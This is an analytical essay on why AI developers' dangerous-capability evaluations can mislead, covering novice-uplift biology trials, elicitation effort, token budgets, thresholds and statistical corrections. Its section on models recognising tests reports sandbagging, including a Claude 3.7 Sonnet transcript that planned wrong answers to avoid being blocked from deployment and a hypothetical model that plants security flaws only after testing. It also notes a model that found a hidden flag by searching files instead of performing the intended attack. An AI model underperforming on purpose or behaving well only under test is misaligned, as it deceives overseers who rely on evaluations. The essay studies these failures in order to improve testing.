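*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to test directly, in a laboratory, whether AI helps novices. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block some answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

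Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). This would have surprised anyone who expected the virology scores to carry over to the laboratory, but nine successes were too few to measure the effect precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

Other results from the same trial look less reassuring:

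| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, participants with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the last row is statistically significant, and the other two are not. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis devised after the trial, they combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

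A company that wanted to show its model was harmless could quote the first row, a critic could quote the last, and both figures would be accurate. Hong and colleagues named completion of the core tasks as their main outcome before the trial began, so readers can tell that they didn't pick it because of the result. But registering an outcome in advance doesn't make it the right one for every purpose. A regulator worried about people who have more than eight weeks might care more about how far the novices got than about how many finished.

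A different kind of trial gave a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and did coding tasks on a computer. With AI, their accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, since their accuracy with AI was about three and a half times their accuracy without it. In many cases, novices with AI did about as well as experts or better.

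One trial measured whether AI helps novices answer difficult questions, and the other measured whether it helps them complete experiments, so the two don't contradict each other. A regulator deciding how much to worry about novices in laboratories should give more weight to the laboratory trial, but should be careful about how it explains the result.

One explanation is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work. If so, better models might not help them much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models frequently suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the accuracy of such advice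 had risen by 2026. The trial is therefore good evidence about models from mid-2025 but weaker evidence about current ones, which may no longer make the mistakes that held those novices back.

The trial may also have set a harder task than the one that matters most. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that security experts risk relying too much on novices' inexperience. If that is right, the low completion rate in both groups is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Replacing the trial with a quiz would still be wrong. A better test would use current models and the laboratory tasks that biosecurity experts consider most relevant, and it would last long enough for more than nine people to finish. The time required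 makes this difficult. A quiz takes an afternoon, but results from an eight-week trial can arrive after developers have replaced the models.

### Tests that developers know in advance

Even a valid test loses much of its value if the developer knows the questions before finishing the model. Training on them can let a dangerous model pass as easily as a safe one, as with private practice on the fictional test.

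Cryptographic proof of the score doesn't solve this problem. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model could be certified as over 99 percent accurate on an audit's data yet be less than 30 percent accurate on fresh samples of the same kind.

A developer can gain an advantage on a benchmark without copying its questions. Branford and Kraft describe a suspicion that developers get high scores on SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, by training on examples chosen to resemble its tasks. The effect is similar to memorisation, but a search for copied questions wouldn't find it. The model may have become better at programming in general or only at problems of that type, and readers can't tell which from the benchmark score alone.

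Even the possibility of advance knowledge can weaken a result. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it promoted the model's score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and according to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations had agreed to keep this secret until the announcement. They also had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. Branford and Kraft call this a scandal that invalidates the very idea of evaluation. That claim goes further than their evidence, which doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement. But outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that it hadn't, and a signature on the score would not have let them check.

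Public tests have advantages because researchers can find mistakes in them, developers know what standard to meet, and anyone can compare models on the same questions. A regulator can keep some of these advantages by publishing the dangers it will test for, the format and the pass mark, while keeping the questions secret and drawing new ones for each model. It should be more cautious about a secret test designed by the developer, because it may be unable to work out which dangerous models would pass. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example at least knew how the investigation worked, and could calculate that half of the people it identified as guilty were innocent.

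## Does a low score mean the model cannot do it, or that the testers did not try hard enough?

A regulator could choose its own test, run the model as an agent with a browser, keep the questions secret, and still get a low score from a dangerous model. If the agent fails every task, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it a clumsy prompt, the wrong tools or too little time, and the score would be the same in either case.

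### The parts of elicitation

Elicitation, the work of bringing out the most a model can do, has several parts:

- Prompts. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risks, before releasing it in February 2025, its staff studied failed attempts and wrote new prompts to deal with them.
- Tools. A model that can run code can check its own work. For its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic gave the same model a practice machine with standard hacking software.
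- Attempts. Testers decide how many tries the model gets at each task and whether one success is enough.
- Computing budget. This is usually a limit on the tokens a model can read and write before the software stops it.
- Scaffold. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent with a scaffold called CORE-Agent and 78 percent with Anthropic's Claude Code. The older Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points better with CORE-Agent, so testers can't assume that last year's best scaffold suits a new model.
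- Versions without refusals. Developers can make a "helpful-only" version of a model, without the safeguards that make it refuse. Otherwise testers may mistake refusal for inability, as a reader could have done with the model that kept apologising in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking puzzles.
- Extra training. Training on a few good answers can bring out an ability that prompts miss, and anyone can do this once a model's weights are public. With enough training, though, the testers are teaching the model something new.

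### Why the error runs one way

In tests of dangerous abilities, weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, never more. A model that breaks into a practice machine has shown that it can. If it fails, it might have succeeded with a better prompt or a second attempt. A low score is therefore a lower limit on the model's ability, which may be much higher.

Testers also have to check how the model succeeded. In one of Anthropic's hacking puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the hidden string by searching the computer's files instead of carrying out the intended attack. A reviewer can spot a false success like this by reading the transcript, but can't learn from it what the model would have done with a tool it didn't have.

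The fictional test has the same bias. Its 5 failures prove that the model will sometimes help, but the other 195 requests were each refused only once, in one wording. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request.

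An attestation can prove that the model had one attempt at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and no internet access. The chip's measurement can't establish whether a competent team would have allowed ten attempts, 50 million tokens and a browser, because that depends on the model and the people who might misuse it.

### Counting several attempts

The formula for a developer's odds of a lucky pass also applies here. If p is a model's chance of completing a dangerous task in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

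1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10 percent chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, it has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. One tester could accurately report that the model succeeds 10 percent of the time, and another that it usually succeeds within ten attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 30 attempts | Within 50 attempts |
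|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 39% |
| 2.5% | 22% | 53% | 72% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 99.5% |

Testers can't get these figures from an average over many different tasks because, as with hidden runs, the model may fail on the same requests every time. In the fictional case, ten attempts at each of the 200 requests would get help with about 45 of them if every attempt has the same 2.5 percent chance of success, but with only 5 if the model helps with the same 5 every time. Testers have to make the extra attempts to find the real number.

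One of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how much a result can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed. The model had to remove duplicates from a dataset, and Anthropic's threshold was a 20 percent success rate. The model succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, or 13 percent, which Anthropic described as below the threshold but close to it. At that rate, the model would succeed at least once in ten attempts 76 percent of the time. Anthropic followed its own rule, because it had set the threshold for single attempts, but a user who can make several attempts and recognise a good result would succeed more than 13 percent of the time.

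Giving a model several attempts at a test task matches real use when a failed attempt has few consequences and the user can tell which attempt worked. A criminal trying to unlock a stolen laptop can run fifty programs and needs only one to succeed. But someone attacking a bank's live network may set off an alarm on the first failure, and a novice in a laboratory may need weeks for each attempt and may be unable to tell good advice from bad.

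*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 review by AI Lab Watch, quotes another reason Anthropic once gave for allowing ten attempts. Anthropic expected that a model that passes a task 10 percent of the time could probably be made much more reliable without much effort. This argument applies even when real users get only one try, because it concerns what the model could do after modest improvement.

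### Research tasks at Anthropic and Google

RE-Bench is METR's set of seven research engineering tasks, such as making a program that trains a model run faster. A model scores 0 if its solution is only as good as the working but poor one it is given, and 1 if it matches an expert's. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had averaged 0.24 on modified versions of four of the tasks. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic measured 0.21 for the preceding model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), while METR had measured 0.51. The two teams' scores for that same model differed by about ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models.

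Anthropic wrote that differences in infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable to METR's reported scores", and that it aimed to reduce these differences. AI Lab Watch assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse than METR's. How each team combined its runs could also explain part of the gap. METR's original method for RE-Bench takes the best of several runs, while Anthropic reported an average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's caution was accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it which figure was closer to what the model could do.

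Google's score for Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench changed even more, and the cause is clearer. AI Lab Watch reports that Google DeepMind first published a score of about 0.15 and later recalculated it to allow several attempts, which raised it to about 0.72. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, gives 0.73.

The technical report that followed in June, Google's *Gemini 2.5*, explains how the calculation works. Google used five of the seven tasks, leaving out two that required internet access, and gave the agent 32 hours on each, split into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Google made 64 of the shorter runs, repeatedly drew 43 of them at random, and took the best score from each draw. In one task, the agent can't see its own score, so it couldn't pick out its best run. Google used the average for that task, which is the right choice for any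 test where the user can't identify the best attempt.

The higher score didn't change Google's conclusion. Google had set its warning level for this test above human performance because it expected AI systems to match people early at short, self-contained tasks. If the warning level had been 0.5, the method of counting would have determined whether the model reached it.

Developers have a commercial reason to try harder on some tests than on others. A high score on a programming benchmark attracts customers, while a high score on a test of dangerous abilities can delay a release. For SWE-bench Verified, Google generated several solutions to each problem and used the model itself to rescore them. Google also made repeated attempts in its hacking tests, allowing 10 to 50 per challenge and counting the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

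### Meta's hacking tests

A cruder failure occurred in 2024, when Meta concluded from low scores on its CyberSecEval 2 benchmark that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. Other researchers repeated the tests but let the model reason step by step and use tools. On one set of tasks, the score rose from 5 to 100 percent.

AI Lab Watch notes that the model still didn't have dangerous hacking abilities. Meta's conclusion may therefore have been correct, but its tests couldn't support it. Reasoning and tools have since become normal in tests of agents, so this case is a poor guide to how large the gap is today.

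### Larger computing budgets

Testers who provide good tools still have to decide when to stop a run, and this choice can change a model's measured ability severalfold. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *More compute, more capability*, which estimates time horizons as METR does, but for hacking tasks and an 80 percent success rate. For the most capable models, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

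If a regulator required stronger safeguards at 8 hours, the same model would fall below the limit in one test and far above it in the other. Both records could be authentic and state the budget correctly.

A fixed token budget gives an agent a full attempt at short tasks but runs out on the longest ones. AISI found that when a task takes a person ten times as long, an agent needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens, although individual tasks vary widely. About 8 percent of the hacking tasks needed at least 10 million tokens. On a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget under 30 million tokens.

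The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in task length was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A regulator that keeps the same budget every year will therefore underestimate new models more than it underestimated old ones.

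More tokens don't help on every test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with larger token budgets on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The software summarised earlier work when a run grew too long for the model to read at once, and the models could submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain over the budget published tests typically allow.

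| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
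| HealthBench (health advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because testers already allow large budgets. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 625 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

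#### Checking whether the budget was large enough

Testers can check whether a model's score was still rising when they stopped. If y(B) is the score with a budget of B tokens, McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope as

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The quantity g is the gain, in percentage points, that a tenfold increase in budget would bring if the score kept rising at the same rate. For example, if doubling the budget raises the score from 60 to 62 percent, g is 6.6 points. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when g is below 1. On AISI's 71 hacking puzzles, g was still above 1 for all ten models at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower limits on what the models can do.

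A flat curve is better evidence that a model has reached its limit, but it isn't proof. A cap on the number of steps, a time limit or poor handling of long texts can also stop a score from rising. McFadyen and colleagues caution that different tools or scaffolds might have produced larger gains on the benchmarks where extra tokens raised scores little.

### When a model recognises the test

More effort from testers may not help if the model holds back. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. A model might likewise behave well only during tests, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In one transcript reproduced in the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had read that a high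 biology score would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that this might be a test of its ethics and submitted the correct ones.

An example from Kovařík and colleagues shows how much the value of a test result depends on the model behaving the same way in tests and in use. Suppose a coding model is equally likely to be trustworthy or to be one that secretly plants security flaws in 1 percent of its programs. If it writes 1,000 programs under test without planting a flaw, the chance that it is untrustworthy falls below 1 in 20,000. But if an untrustworthy model can always recognise a test and waits until afterwards to plant flaws, it will pass too, so the chance stays at 1 in 2 however many tests the model passes.

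Testers can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. In an April 2026 report on whether models would sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of being under test in 36 percent of cases when it reasoned before acting. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in only 17 percent. Yet when the testers asked the models directly, the Opus version was slightly better at telling these tests from real use.

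### The case against unlimited effort

Testers can't keep going until every possible improvement has failed. In March 2026, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget in its cyber tests added about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also found that performance on two simulated attacks rose steadily with the budget, with no plateau. A rule requiring testers to reach a model's limit might therefore be impossible to satisfy.

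Heavy elicitation can also overstate what real users achieve. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in a run and, on most benchmarks, counted the run as a success if any answer was correct. When they scored only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, which is arguably closer to real use, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

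In half of the runs, the software also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. A hacker often gets such feedback because an attack either works or fails, while someone asking a difficult scientific question usually has nobody to supply it. The higher figure is therefore more relevant to hacking than to scientific advice.

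A low score may also mean that the model lacked a specialised scaffold. With software that handled the technical details of each attack, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole all the target data in two of Anthropic's three large simulated networks. Without that software, it solved none of the four network puzzles Anthropic gave it, although those were different tasks. Anthropic didn't treat the result with the software as a sign of immediate harm because the software didn't yet work outside these simulations.

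These objections are good reasons to decide whose effort a test should imitate. As McFadyen and colleagues write, high-budget results tell us about well-funded groups, and low-budget results about people with few resources. A regulator worried about petty fraud may learn enough from a few dollars' worth of attempts, but that would be a poor test of what a foreign intelligence service could do with the same model.

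A developer can also leave a margin for error. Google sets its warning levels well below the abilities it considers dangerous, so that if a model stays under them, its successors are unlikely to become dangerous before the next round of tests. But if weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, less of that margin remains for the progress it was meant to cover. On RE-Bench, the change from about 0.15 to about 0.72 would have exceeded most plausible margins.

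The right testing budget also depends on whether the developer can reverse the release. AISI notes that as tokens get cheaper, many more people will be able to afford budgets that few can afford now. A developer that hosts its own model can retest it as prices fall and restrict access if necessary. But a developer can't withdraw weights it has published, so before publishing them it should test with the budget that users are likely to be able to afford several years later.

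## How can accurate numbers support a misleading conclusion?

Suppose the developer in the fictional case has hidden no runs, chosen a suitable test and tried hard to make the model misbehave. The model still fails on 5 of 200 requests. The developer can report that a rival's model failed 10 times. It can also report that the change since its own last model, which failed twice, isn't statistically significant. Both statements could be true, and signed records would support them, but neither shows that 5 failures are few enough. In this case the regulator can apply its own limit, but when nobody has set one, readers often have only the developer's description to go on.

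### A score without a threshold

OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025. The company's Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards before the release of a model that reaches the "High" level in biology. The system card for *Deep research*, an earlier OpenAI product, describes that level as helping novices create known biological or chemical threats, but the description doesn't include a score.

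In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the company concluded that o3 was below High but that its models were "on the cusp" of it. The card has four sets of biology results:

| Test | How o3 did | Human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage, without refusals | None given |
| 350 multiple-choice questions on virology experiments | Above the human average | Average 40% |
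| 108 written answers on faulty laboratory protocols | Below the median expert, except for one version that could browse the web | Median 42%, consensus 54% |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | Above the 80th-percentile expert, below the consensus | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% |

A reader can't conclude from these results that o3 was "on the cusp", because OpenAI didn't say which scores would have crossed the threshold or which would have been reassuring. Even GPT-4o, a much older model, beat the human average on the virology questions. On the hands-on questions, o3 looks strong compared with most individual experts but weak compared with their consensus. The first comparison seems more relevant to a novice, who is unlikely to have a panel of experts to consult, but OpenAI didn't say which one it used.

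OpenAI had already used the phrase "on the cusp" for Deep research, so the same phrase described models with different scores. In June 2025, its executives said they expected some of o3's successors to reach the High level, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT Agent that classification, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. The forecast was right, but an outsider couldn't have worked out from the o3 results how much better a model had to be to reach High.

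According to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, OpenAI reported that o1-preview scored 81 percent on one benchmark but did not mention that experts using Google had scored about 79 percent. OpenAI later began to publish more human scores.

### Less dangerous than a dangerous model

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. It applied stricter protections, called ASL-3, to Opus 4 as a precaution. These protections are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction, and Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 was such a model. It released Sonnet 4 without these protections.

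Anthropic justified the difference by repeatedly comparing the two models. It wrote that Sonnet 4 had improved on some virology tasks, but "to a significantly lower degree than Claude Opus 4". AI Lab Watch objected that this doesn't show that Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous abilities. A model weaker than a safe model is probably safe too, but Anthropic had just declined to say that Opus 4 was safe without extra protections.

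Anthropic's results are less reassuring when compared with its own thresholds. For two long virology tasks, it had decided that a score below 50 percent would rule out dangerous ability, a score above 80 percent would establish it, and anything in between would need more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83 and 72 percent. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 percent, in the middle range on both. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold". That is true, but Anthropic's stated aim for Sonnet 4 was to rule out dangerous ability, which required scores below 50 percent. On a separate set of virology questions, Anthropic had set the threshold at the experts' average score of 22.1 percent, and every model it tested scored above that.

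The middle zone required more evaluation, and Anthropic had done some. It gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, compared with 42 percent for those who also had Sonnet 4 and 63 percent for those with Opus 4. Anthropic had decided that risk would stay acceptable if a model multiplied scores by up to 2.8, and that a factor of 5 would add significant risk. Sonnet 4 multiplied scores by 1.7 and Opus 4 by 2.5. Biosecurity staff at the consulting firm Deloitte also found Sonnet 4 about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released under the lower standard. This comparison is much more useful than the one with Opus 4 if the case for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was sound.

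No model could have reached the upper threshold of 5 in that trial, because the internet-only group scored 25 percent and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. The lower threshold of 2.8 was usable, but with such small groups, a modest change in the internet-only average could have changed the result. If that group had averaged 20 percent, Opus 4's factor would have been 3.2 instead of 2.5, which is above the threshold. Sonnet 4 would have exceeded the threshold only if the group had averaged 15 percent or less. Anthropic sensibly judged that Opus 4's 2.5 was too close to the threshold to count as a pass, which was stricter than its own rule.

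Anthropic acknowledged a similar risk in comparing new models with the previous one. On SecureBio's test of creative biology, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 41 percent, and the new models scored 37 and 45 percent. SecureBio expected human experts to score about 10 percent. Anthropic took the similar scores as weak evidence that ability hadn't jumped, but not as strong evidence of safety, because a model can cross an important threshold unnoticed through a series of small changes.

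A capability ranking can support a decision about safeguards if the new model ranks below models that already have similar ones. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, Anthropic chose cybersecurity safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which it considers more capable. If those safeguards are enough for the stronger models, they should be enough for Sonnet 5.

### A caveat that disappeared

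LAB-Bench is a public multiple-choice test of skills used in biology research. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic wrote in discussing Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it considered its LAB-Bench test "saturated", meaning that scores had become too high for the test to rule out dangerous ability.

Three months later, Anthropic again used four LAB-Bench tasks to evaluate the Claude 4 models, but didn't repeat the warning. It set the threshold at human-level performance on all four. Opus 4 matched or beat humans on three tasks but did much worse on the fourth, which involves interpreting figures from papers. Sonnet 4 was "nearing the human baseline". Someone who read only the Claude 4 card would conclude that both models were below the threshold, and wouldn't learn that Anthropic had stopped trusting the test.

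Anthropic probably wasn't trying to hide the test's weakness, since in the same card it described its virology questions as saturated and a programming task as no longer valid for ruling out dangerous ability. Somebody may have forgotten the LAB-Bench warning, or Anthropic may have changed its mind. AI Lab Watch accepts that companies might be able to justify some unexplained changes like this.

The damage was also limited. Anthropic didn't clear Opus 4, so it can't have wrongly cleared that model because of a weak test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates LAB-Bench well below the virology questions as evidence about weapons, partly because LAB-Bench's creators didn't design it to measure dangerous skills. But the missing sentence mattered for Sonnet 4, because its release did depend on ruling danger out. Even if both cards were signed and unaltered,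 a reader would have to compare them to notice the omission.

### "Not statistically significant"

In January 2024, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people find the information needed to make a biological threat. The result is dated because GPT-4 is obsolete, but the argument over the test's statistics applies to any small trial.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people at student level. Researchers randomly gave 25 people in each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 only the internet. The experts' version of GPT-4 didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone did five tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Graders who didn't know which answers had involved GPT-4 scored them for accuracy, completeness and innovation.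 The researchers also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI reported that none of the differences were statistically significant.

That finding depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers usually call a result significant if a gap that large would arise less than 5 percent of the time when there is no real effect. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 23 percent. The Bonferroni correction prevents this increase by dividing the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each of five tests must meet a 1 percent standard. OpenAI tested every measure, task and group separately, which would make 50 tests and a standard of 0.1 percent if it counted them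 all. It didn't publish the number it used. In a footnote, it said the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction.

#### The critics

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was wrong because the study had one obvious question, whether access to GPT-4 makes people more accurate. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan agreed in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, arguing that the five tasks were parts of one project, so OpenAI should have added their scores together. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, added that the scoring could hide useful knowledge, because somebody who missed an early step got no credit for later ones and could score about the same as somebody who knew nothing.

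Marcus and Chan are right about the main question. The total was the natural thing to test, and OpenAI should have put that result in the text instead of a footnote. But some of Marcus's other arguments overstate the evidence. He compares the experts' gains on all five tasks to five coins landing tails, which happens by chance once in 32 tries. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group had better biologists by chance, it would have tended to lead on all of them.

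Marcus also points out that experts with GPT-4 were four times as likely to do well on the formulation task, which concerns preparing an agent for release. Four of 25 experts with GPT-4 did well, compared with 1 of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference and five experts were going to do well anyway, a random split would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group 17 percent of the time. The correction is also meant to account for picking the most striking of five tasks after seeing the results.

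#### What a study of this size could miss

The chance that a study detects a real effect is called its power. It depends on the number of people, the size of the effect and how much scores vary. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. To see roughly how large, suppose that scores on each task have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that a person's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5. These are assumed values, but they are consistent with OpenAI's footnote. With 25 people per group and OpenAI's one-sided test, the power is:

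| What the researchers test | Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.88 points | Gain they would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The average over all five tasks, in a single test | 63% | 1.1 points |
| One task, corrected for 5 tests | 21% | 1.8 points |
| One task, corrected for 50 tests | 5% | 2.3 points |

If GPT-4 really raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points, the strictest version of the test would miss the gain on any given task 19 times out of 20. Even if OpenAI corrected for only five tests, it would have needed about 105 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain.

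So the study couldn't show that GPT-4 had no effect, and OpenAI didn't claim that it did. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift", and that this wasn't large enough to be conclusive. But one newsletter ran the headline *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, and a forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*. Even OpenAI's "at most" was too strong, because with the spread assumed above, an observed gain of 0.88 points on one task is compatible with a true gain of about 2 points.

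A correction that prevents false alarms also makes a study more likely to miss real effects. In a safety test, missing a real effect can be much worse than a false alarm, as OpenAI wrote in the study. OpenAI later used a looser standard in July 2026, when it compared disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 at a 10 percent significance level with no correction. This makes problems easier to notice, but about one in ten categories with no real change could be flagged by mistake.

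OpenAI also no longer cites how little biological help its leading models offer as a reason to call them safe. It treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biological and chemical risk.

### How far the criticism holds

The o3 and Claude 4 cases both appear in a June 2025 review by AI Lab Watch, a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman. The site argues that developers publish test results and then assert that their models are safe, without explaining how the results support that conclusion or what result would change their minds. It also criticizes weak elicitation and says nobody holds developers accountable for how they test models and interpret the results.

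The review covers biology and hacking tests at three companies. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't consistently or completely help people through the key stages of making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended testing by experts but published results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave no figure for Opus 4's results on three simulated networks, describing them only as "generally higher" than those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had passed two of the three. OpenAI's o3 solved 59 percent of professional-level hacking puzzles when given 12 attempts at each. OpenAI wrote that o3 hadn't "sufficiently" succeeded at them, but didn't define sufficient success.

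The central complaint is correct for the o3 biology results, but AI Lab Watch overstates those results. It writes that OpenAI's models matched or substantially outperformed experts on three of the four tests, but nearly every version scored below the median expert on the written protocol questions. The complaint is weaker for hacking. OpenAI tested o3 on two simulated networks, and the model broke through neither, even with hints. It succeeded only when the testers supplied part of the solution in code. A reader can understand why that result is reassuring without a numerical threshold.

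A threshold helps only if the developer explains why the danger starts there, so publishing thresholds alone wouldn't satisfy the review either. Anthropic published thresholds for most of its biology tests, and AI Lab Watch calls two of them absurd. One is the unreachable factor of 5. The other applies to a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, where Anthropic would have been concerned only if a model matched or beat experts on more than 80 percent. A model exactly as good as the experts would beat them on about half. Both Claude 4 models beat them on 17 of the 33, which Anthropic described as well below the threshold.

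AI Lab Watch also writes that o3's results seem to suggest dangerous ability, which is harder to defend than its claim that the results don't rule it out. A model that scores high on a quiz may not help a novice, as Hong and colleagues found in their laboratory trial. Epoch AI concluded that the biology tests then in use weren't strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make weapons, mostly because such tests provide so little information. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in protecting Opus 4, because the tests did make the danger plausible.

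Anthropic gave the closeness of Opus 4's trial result as a reason for not ruling out ASL-3, and then put the ASL-3 protections in place. This is evidence against another of Stein-Perlman's doubts. He has questioned whether the tests matter much, because he doesn't expect the results to change what companies do.

#### The developers' reasons

Developers can reply that no single number decides these cases. For Claude 4, Anthropic combined the planning trial, three days of questioning by Deloitte's staff, tests of agents and written questions. An expert who has spent days trying to get help from a model may learn more than a score can convey. Anthropic also acknowledged the main weakness in this evidence, writing that it wasn't sure how help measured in a test translates into help in the real world. OpenAI had the same problem in its GPT-4 study and called for research on how much extra access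 to information would be dangerous. A company that published an exact threshold without that knowledge would be presenting a guess as a measurement.

That is a good reason to call a threshold provisional, but not to leave it out. A developer could write that it would reconsider if novices with the model scored above 60 percent, and admit that it chose the figure by judgement. Readers could then see whether the developer changed the figure after the results came in.

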